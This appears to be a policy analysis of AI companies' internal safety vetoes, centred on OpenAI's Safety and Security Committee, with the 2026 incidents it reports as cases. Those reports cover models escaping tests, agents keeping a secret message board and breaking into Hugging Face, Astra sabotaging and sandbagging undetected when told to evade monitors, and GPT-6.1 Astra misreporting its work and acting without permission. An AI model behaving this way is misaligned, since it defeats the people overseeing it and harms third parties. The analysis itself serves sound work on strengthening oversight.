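### The agreement with California

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed OpenAI's reorganisation, and OpenAI made commitments to both. Four clauses of its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) define most of the veto.

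Under clause 8, the company's directors and the SSC may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' profits or any other interest. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people) benefits all of humanity. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so managers can't drop it by rewriting a policy.

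Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $500 million. A director has to disregard the shareholders' loss, but can still consider the harm to patients and students who would have used the model that month. An executive could also argue that the mission needs the money, or that a less careful rival would take the lead. So the clause excludes the profit argument only when someone makes it openly. Still, letting directors consider the model's benefits gives some protection against paralysis, because a committee that could consider only danger would have a reason to block every powerful model.

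Under Clause 9, the SSC oversees safety and security processes in developing and deploying models, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. If the company needs the committee's approval before it can act, this right is closer to an ethics board's power than to a clinical hold. But "effective" might also describe an arrangement in which a release goes ahead unless the committee objects.

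The contract should settle this. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendment to the attorney general, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. The California agreement sets no deadline for the committee's decisions, so outsiders don't know two of the eight parts of any veto: how long the committee has to decide and what the default rule is.

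Under Clause 10, the SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything that board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about AI safety and security.

This protects only the chair, since the other members of the committee may serve on both boards. Directors who do must take yearly training in their separate duties, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer. The chair's information also comes second-hand, so if managers keep a near miss from the company's board, it won't be in the papers the chair sees.

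Clause 13 could help with that. It requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff, research and access to models it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC's part-time members could use this clause to get full-time reviewers who test models and question engineers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

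Under clause 11, the SSC can require safety measures up to and including a halt to a release, even where the company's "risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This is a sensible way to handle cases like the harbour's battery ferry, because the committee can act on a danger that nobody thought to list. Leadership also can't take away the committee's power just by raising a threshold. However, the thresholds no longer protect the company against an unfounded block, which leaves only the words "safety and security" as protection.

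Nothing in the agreement lets the company override the SSC. The nonprofit's board created the committee and could presumably reduce its powers. OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general before any material change, but would not need its consent. The clause sets no minimum notice period, whereas a change to the company's mission requires at least 21 days' written notice.

OpenAI's agreement with California is much firmer than a company policy, because neither side can end it alone and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But only California and OpenAI are parties, so an employee who thinks the committee has neglected its duty can complain to the attorney general but can't enforce the agreement.

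Delaware obtained much the same terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the clauses on board membership together require that, within a year, at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026, about two months before the deadline, OpenAI had added two directors, but each sat on both boards.

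### How other companies divide the decision

Anthropic has put its most independent people further from the decision. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer, an employee, also approved relevant training decisions and reported serious breaches to the board. Before deploying a model, the two had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

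The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. It cannot itself hold back a model. It can change the board, which can replace the chief executive, but dismissing people is a blunter power than a veto. Anthropic also designed the trust in 2023 so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without its consent.

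OpenAI's SSC can halt an individual release, but it shares directors with the company. Anthropic's trust is better protected from shareholders' interests, but it may learn of a dangerous release only shortly before it happens and has no direct way to stop it. A company could combine the two by letting trustees like Anthropic's appoint a small committee that can halt releases, as the SSC can.

Google DeepMind keeps the decision inside the company. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. An earlier version named several such bodies, all within Google, including a safety council led by Shane Legg, one of the laboratory's founders.

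Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development of a model if the company could not reduce its catastrophic risks, and for not releasing a model with somewhat lower risks. A leadership team made the decision. xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a framework in August 2025 that relied on test scores and made named staff responsible for particular risks. Neither framework set up a separate body that could refuse the company's leaders, so both depend on leaders restraining themselves and neither contains a safety veto.

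| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering event | A planned release or other major deployment, or a model that may be Critical | Signs that a model has reached a capability threshold | A model reaches a critical capability level |
| Grounds | "Safety and security", judged only by the mission | Catastrophic risk without adequate safeguards | An inadequate safety case |
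| Holder | SSC, after the chief executive's decision | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Internal governance body |
| Override | None published; the nonprofit's board could probably change the SSC's powers | The board, most of which the trust elects | None published |
| Information rights | Chair sees the company board's papers; SSC can demand reports | Board and trust receive the decision and evidence before deployment | Internal body receives the safety case |
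| Publicity | Test results and safeguards for major releases; no regular account of SSC decisions | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports | Reports on individual models |

None of the three companies promised a public log of blocks like the harbour's. Without one, outsiders can't see which models a company's committee held back, or why.

### Release, internal use and training

A veto that covers only releases can't prevent harm that a model does before customers get it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). So a committee that could only stop releases would never have considered that model.

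OpenAI's documents differ on how early the controls begin. Its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers models deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight.

| | Training | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
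| Preparedness Framework, High | Security controls | Extra safeguards before large-scale use, for cyber capability | Safeguards required |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has set standards for safeguards | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Not covered separately | Covered in some cases | Covered |
| California agreement | SSC oversees; approval right unclear | SSC oversees; approval right unclear | SSC may halt |

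The framework that the company wrote for regulators therefore reaches back the least. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points out that California law penalizes OpenAI only for violating the weaker document. The worry is reasonable, because punishing a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less.

The criticism is only partly right about the content, though. The legal framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as separate categories. A designer could combine the legal framework's lower harm threshold with the Preparedness Framework's earlier trigger.

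In 2026 OpenAI moved its controls to an earlier stage. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it treated that doubt as enough reason to tighten security. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, OpenAI's first. Unlike NASA before the Challenger launch, OpenAI put the burden of proof on whoever believed the model was safe, at least when choosing security controls.

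OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster kind of block. Automated monitors watch the more capable models during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and during tests that involve software tools. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the activity has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

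Here, indecision leads to a block, the reverse of the FDA's default for new trials. The earlier rule about unreviewed proposals shows why. If one unresolved alert in 200 is a real escape, pausing is the better choice when an escape is more than 199 times as harmful as a pause. A break-in at another company will usually be that much worse than a few lost hours of training. The weak point is the word "expected", because a team facing a deadline may treat an expectation as advice.

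A model could also keep running for an hour between detection and the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a later version of the controls. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job halts automatically, without anyone having to persuade a manager.

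Blocking training has real costs. OpenAI reported that its new security work had caused expensive delays to research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watched. Some safety research also needs the very models that a pause would make unavailable. OpenAI tried to limit that problem by moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which is a good exception to write into any rule on pauses. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.)

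OpenAI has also begun to ask for reasons before training continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, though it treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Under the November plan, a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code.

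The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and the SSC oversees them, but this does not clearly give the SSC a veto over training. The SSC could claim one because clause 9 mentions model development and a pause might count as a safety measure under clause 11. However, the only thing clause 11 explicitly mentions blocking is a release.

A part-time committee could not sensibly approve every training run. Staff on duty should be able to pause a run immediately, and the company should need the committee's consent only to restart one after a serious breach. The committee would then make a handful of decisions a year, when managers are under the most pressure to resume.

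### What counts as "safety and security"

The California agreement never defines "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The phrase may matter more than its drafters intended, because it determines which actions the SSC can review and, under clause 8, when directors must disregard shareholders' interests.

Suppose the company wants to cut the testing time for a new model from six weeks to two, to match a rival's launch. If this is classified as a safety decision, the SSC can refuse it and must ignore profit. If it is classified as a scheduling decision, the committee might never hear of it, and the directors can weigh the revenue. Managers can therefore avoid the veto without bribing or bullying anyone by choosing how to classify the decision, as the harbour's ferry companies did when they renamed their night trips.

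This is corrosive capture if it is deliberate, but it could also be innocent. An engineer who weakens a network boundary to save time may think of it as maintenance. Either way, the committee sees less than its written powers suggest.

The same phrase can also cover too much. An AI company has to consider teenagers' mental health, political bias, copyright, lost jobs and military customers, and any of these can sound like a question of safety. The California agreement has a separate clause on reducing risks to teenagers, so it is uncertain whether the SSC can block a product on that ground. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. Such a contract may well deserve scrutiny, but the veto is no longer narrow if committee members can block the contract because they dislike military work.

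OpenAI's mission makes it easier for the veto's scope to widen. Under the Common Rule, ethics boards should disregard the long-range social effects of research, but OpenAI's directors must consider what benefits humanity, which consists largely of such effects. Clause 8 firmly excludes selfish reasons but does little to limit unselfish ones, so a member who thinks a model will put translators out of work could block it in good conscience.

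OpenAI's two frameworks also leave this question open. The 2025 framework leaves persuasion to other policies because it doesn't fit the definition of severe harm. The 2026 framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among its main risks, but describes the company's approach as exploratory. An SSC member worried about a model that is unusually good at changing voters' minds can cite the 2026 framework, and a manager who wants to release the model can cite the 2025 one.

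An undefined term has the advantage that it can cover unforeseen risks. Few people in 2024 would have thought to list a message board where AI agents swap files, and a rigid definition might have excluded it. An AI company could keep that flexibility as the FDA does, by covering any serious risk of death, injury, large-scale damage or loss of control over a model, whatever the cause. Like the Internet Engineering Steering Group, it could then exclude a few predictable misuses, such as vetoes based on disapproval of a customer's politics.

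Someone outside both the company and the committee still needs to decide whether doubtful cases fall within the veto's scope. If the ruling came within a few days, and the company treated the issue as a safety issue until then, managers would gain very little by labeling it as something else. Publishing the rulings, with trade secrets removed, would gradually build the definition of a safety issue that the agreement lacks.

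### Government powers to stop a model

These committees' weaknesses would matter less if the state had the power to stop a dangerous model. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

The US review is voluntary. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The order expressly does not authorise licensing or advance clearance. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers, so outsiders can't check whether the government missed one.

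US agencies reviewing an AI model can only advise, whereas the FDA can block a new drug trial during its 30-day review. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had asked for no changes to Astra. This is mildly reassuring if the reviewers had enough time and skill, but as The Next Web points out, OpenAI didn't need their approval. A warning might still influence a company, since it would have trouble explaining to a court after an accident why it had ignored one.

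The European Commission has stronger powers, but they apply later. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models if a provider's documents are inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

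That power resembles a clinical hold on a trial already under way. It works reasonably well for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch off access, but badly for one whose files anyone can download, because a recall can't retrieve the copies. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission could act against a dangerous internal test.

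California and Delaware can't order OpenAI to hold back a model under the commitments they obtained, but they can try to make the company respect the powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can give that order. This takes less technical skill than judging a model, because a state lawyer only has to find out whether the SSC received the relevant information and whether OpenAI obeyed its decision. The approach works only for a company that has promised a government that it will have such a committee, and Anthropic, Google and Meta had no comparable agreement in force.

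## How AI companies' vetoes have been used, bypassed and weakened

Before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its biggest investor. The board was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India before the board had evaluated it.

The episode came up in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A TechCrunch report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, summarises the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need people to follow its safety procedures reliably once the technology became more powerful.

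Microsoft made this decision, and the board had no chance to object. An override would at least have shown that someone had considered the danger and accepted it. A bypass that causes no harm can also persuade people that the review was unnecessary, much as NASA came to accept foam strikes.

The board was weak partly because Microsoft already had the model and could release it without anyone else's help. Companies can make this kind of bypass harder by setting up their release software to reject any model that lacks a reviewer's digital signature.

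### The board that dismissed the chief executive

The India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that OpenAI's staff sided with Altman and that Microsoft worked to restore him. The dismissal had coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, so many of them had money at stake. The board reinstated Altman within a week, and the members who opposed him stepped down.

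The board formally controlled the company, but its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, was too drastic to use over a single decision. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $50 million, while dismissing its chief executive would cost it $5 billion. If an unreviewed product has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million. A month's delay is worthwhile if the review would remove most of that danger, but a dismissal is not. A board that could only dismiss the chief executive would therefore have to let the product go ahead.

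OpenAI's directors also lacked information. McCauley said that they could not trust the information they were given enough to make informed decisions, and that Altman had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT. The directors could not have used a power to delay releases if they did not know a release was planned.

The crisis is imperfect evidence about safety vetoes because it was about more than safety. Senior employees had complained about Altman's management style, and directors were concerned that he had not disclosed possible conflicts of interest. McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly, since leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal".

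### Two formal delays

The SSC has the narrower power that the 2023 board needed. For more than a year, however, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever used that power. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), SSC chair Zico Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

He answered six months later, as a witness in the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

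This is the best evidence that the SSC has affected releases. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't judge whether the delays were justified. They also don't know whether the two formal delays came from 10 reviews or 100, so they can't tell how often the committee formally delays a release.

The lack of resistance is much more reassuring if the committee asked for delays that hurt the company than if it asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. Kolter also spoke of "requesting" delays, although the California agreement allows the committee to require them, a difference that will matter only if a chief executive refuses a request.

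The informal delays are even harder to assess. A reviewer can delay a release as effectively by asking a question as by issuing an order, as drug companies have found with the FDA. If OpenAI ever published a log of only the formal blocks, the log would omit most of the times the committee slowed a model down.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026. OpenAI researchers later dated the start of the AI agents' secret message board to the same day. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing, and some went on to break into Hugging Face.

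Not For Private Gain describes several points at which OpenAI could have stopped its models. A team noticed the messages in May but didn't understand their significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The company didn't realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

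OpenAI's employees seem to have made all these decisions. The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes or whether it had any say in restarting the tests. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

The committee may have known and agreed to continue, but more likely nobody told it. Responders who thought an incident too minor to stop a test would have had little reason to report it to a committee of part-time directors. A veto holder needs automatic reports of certain events, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet, even when staff consider them harmless.

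### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times:

| What stopped | Reason | Who acted, as far as the public knows | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Management | Staff restarted jobs one by one under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The break-in, and evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | Management | Smaller runs resumed first, and the largest restarted on 28 August |
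| Astra work that didn't meet new security rules, from 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical threshold | Management, under its own framework | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, September | A research model reached an outside chatbot | Staff stopped the run, and management paused other work | Work resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI abandoned that run |
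| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Failures in safety tests | Management, after researchers objected | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November |

The company's published accounts of the August pauses do not mention the SSC. The SSC may have pressed for the pauses in private, but as far as the public evidence shows, management imposed them. No government is known to have ordered any of them.

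These pauses were expensive, and OpenAI made them without waiting for a regulator's demand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown on Astra. So a written policy restrained OpenAI even though the company could have rewritten it.

The people who ordered the pauses also decided when to end them. In a clinical hold, the drug company says it has fixed the problem and the FDA decides whether it has. At OpenAI, management did both jobs while under pressure to catch up. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, describing "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere. Someone who feels that urgency may still judge the evidence fairly, but it would be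 safer for someone else to check it.

OpenAI's emergency controls partly failed in the September incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

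Detection worked well, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours, whereas OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Fast detection is of little use to a veto holder if an order to stop may take hours to carry out. This failure helps explain why OpenAI's later design also cuts off a model's output if the shutdown system breaks.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

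OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities, and two days after confirming that it did. OpenAI's framework allows such a release if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards met this standard, and published some of its evidence.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation of the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

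These are large improvements, but the model alone still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests, so OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards to stop those. A score of zero is also weaker evidence when there are few tests. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which also counted against release. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had mostly done this under instruction and broke fewer safety rules overall. That is a reasonable defence of the release, but monitoring was one of the main safeguards the company had strengthened to make Astra safe enough.

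The Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI was supposed to write before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not published the update when it declared Astra Critical, so the coalition Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that the framework needed to change.

The objection seems right even if the safeguards were good. A company that sets the pass mark after seeing the test results will find it hard to fail its own model, however honest its staff are. The SSC would also have found it harder to refuse the release, because it had no agreed standard to cite. OpenAI did not say in its public statements on the release whether the committee reviewed it.

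### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Later that month OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, the Wall Street Journal reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

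Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The Journal described the release as scrapped, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that it was delayed. Both relied on Jain, who told the AP that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's next public version was GPT-6.2, so in practice customers waited several more weeks for an improved model.

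This is the clearest public case of an AI company blocking a finished model on safety grounds. Managers gave up a product that was almost ready, which suggests that OpenAI's internal process can block a release. Neither fault is among the three dangerous abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so a veto limited to the framework's thresholds might have missed both.

OpenAI had just paused training, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, which makes it harder to know how the company would behave at a quieter time. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. An outside reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard without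 that attention.

### Weakening a veto by rewriting it

A company can also avoid a future block by changing its rules before they apply. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whether or not its rivals promised the same. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026 and needed no outside body's consent to do so.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its critics were not persuaded. In November the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the dropped commitment. It counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

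Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might give the lead to a more reckless one, and withdrawing the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later. But people valued the promise because it did not depend on rivals making one too. If a commitment lapses when rivals race ahead, it offers little protection in the situation that worries people most.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's old promise had a similar exception for cases where a rival had already created a serious danger.

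Such clauses make some sense for misuse, because if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, refusing it may mainly inconvenience honest customers. They make less sense for models that might escape human control, because each one adds a separate danger. If five companies each have a model with an independent 2% chance of a disastrous escape, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The fifth company therefore can't use the risk from the other four models to excuse its own.

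OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits the damage, but the least careful company can still lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's leadership also decides whether to use the clause. Even if it does, the SSC could halt a release, because that power does not depend on those thresholds.

Companies could reduce this pressure by agreeing on common limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan requiring every leading developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal doesn't yet specify the thresholds or how a company would pass the checks.

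But agreements between competitors can break the law. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause at a staff meeting in September. Later that month, TechSpot noted that Altman's support for a similar call by Anthropic's chief executive had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Large companies could use a joint pause to hold back smaller rivals, as the steel conduit makers did with a safety code. It would be safer for a government or another neutral body to set the limits.

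Rules can also weaken when a company writes a second, narrower set. Not For Private Gain makes this complaint about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) had already said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. That answers the charge that OpenAI has abandoned the stronger rules, but not the worry that it can break them without a legal penalty.

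The people who apply the rules also matter. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded both Campbell's team and its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems announced his departure days before the July break-in. People leave companies for many reasons, but a committee that relies on the company's own safety staff for information is weaker when they leave.

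### The dispute over the SSC

OpenAI's critics doubt that the SSC can do its job. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the SSC could hire staff. Ten months later he co-wrote Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff.

The committee's members all work part-time. If four of them each spent two days a month on the committee, they would have 96 days a year in total, less than half the time of one full-time employee, to oversee a company that trains and tests models continuously. They could make good decisions about a few releases if the evidence was well prepared, but they could not search for problems that managers had missed.

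Not For Private Gain also questions the directors' independence. Besides the overlap between the two boards, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Adam D'Angelo, an original SSC member, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. The nonprofit owned a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion, so a delay that hurt the company could also reduce the money for the nonprofit's charitable work.

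These ties are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that the SSC has been captured. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that a business interest had changed a decision, and nobody has published any. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If directors think of the nonprofit that way, they may leave safety to the company even if nobody pressures them.

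OpenAI can point to the two formal delays and the many informal ones. In September 2026, it also appointed Paul Christiano, who had previously led alignment research at the company. He should bring more technical knowledge to its safety decisions, which had been a weakness. The critics' report came out before his appointment, so it could not have taken this into account.

OpenAI has also added points at which it must stop and check a model. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and the company's November plan requires safety reviews before both internal use and release. These reviews fill a gap, because the old procedure concentrated on release. But employees carry them out, so they strengthen management's control more than the SSC's.

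The critics' complaints about staff and information seem better supported than their doubts about the committee's willingness to act. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee will delay a model when asked to review its release, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that serious decisions can be made without the committee. Appointing one expert, however good, cannot replace a few full-time reviewers with access to OpenAI's systems and a duty to report to the committee.

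OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the dates, reasons and lengths of the SSC's delays, and saying when it first told the committee about the agents' escapes. OpenAI's agreement with California requires an annual public report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to include this information in the first report.

### Models that never leave the company

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought better safeguards would solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

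Keeping a model internal would prevent the public from misusing it, at least until someone stole it. The company could still benefit from the model, for example by using it to write code or design its successor. A company might therefore accept a block on release with little objection and use the model more internally.

OpenAI responded to the report by saying its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's answer addresses the danger more directly, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

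If companies start keeping their best models to themselves, a committee that can only block releases will have less to decide. Whether the SSC also has a say over development depends on its unpublished contract. Outsiders would also have less information, because companies usually publish their most detailed safety results when they release a model.

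## Testing whether a veto works

The number of blocks in a year is weak evidence of whether a veto works. Suppose the harbour's safety officer held no ships last year. The companies may have repaired every fault before filing their sailing plans because they knew the officer would check. The largest company may control the officer. Or the companies may have filed plans only for their safest trips. A high count is just as ambiguous, since the ships may be dangerous, the officer may be timid, or the officer may be holding ships because they are noisy.

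### Measures that tell these apart

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of eligible decisions that reached the holder | Well below 100%, or falling | Unclear rules about what to submit |
| Time to decision | Reviews that take minutes, or a few that take years | Very simple or incomplete proposals |
| Share of blocks on permitted grounds | An outsider can't match the reasons to the charter | Badly written reasons |
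| Reversals and what happened next | Many reversals, with no harm afterwards | Luck, if there were only a few |
| Informal delays | Many long rounds of questions and few formal blocks | Questions that led to real repairs |
| Harm after approval | More accidents than the holder predicted | Riskier proposals than before |

The share of eligible decisions that reach the veto holder is the hardest to measure, because the holder has no record of cases it never saw. An auditor has to start from the organisation's own list of decisions. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product decisions a year and sends 40 to its safety committee, all of them eligible. The auditor reads a random 100 of the other 960 and finds 5 that the committee should have seen. That suggests the committee missed about 48 cases and saw 40 out of 88, or 45%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about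 27% to 72%, but even 72% would be worrying.

The auditor can check whether applicants fix problems before review by comparing early drafts with the versions that reached the veto holder, and by surveying applicants anonymously about what they changed or dropped. If the harbour's companies are repairing ships because of the officer, their maintenance records will show faults repaired shortly before they file, whereas ships will sail with their faults unrepaired if the officer is captured.

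Decisions can be suspiciously fast or suspiciously slow. GAO reported in 1996 that some IRBs spent only a minute or two on each review. To detect slow decisions, the measured time should include time the veto holder spends waiting for answers, and a separate record should show whose turn it was to act. Otherwise a holder can make its decisions look faster by asking another question.

Reversals are weak evidence about a veto until someone checks what happened afterwards. Suppose the harbour board overrides 20 of the officer's holds, and 3 of those ships get into trouble at sea, compared with 3 of the 600 that the officer allowed to sail. Most of the overrides turned out well, but the held ships were 30 times as likely to get into trouble, so the officer was evidently detecting real danger.

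Nobody's bonus should depend on any of these figures, because an officer paid for speed will approve more ships and one whose pay depends on accidents will hold them all.

### The 2009 undercover test

A bad board can also have good figures. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* how GAO investigators had spent over a year testing the IRB system with fakes.

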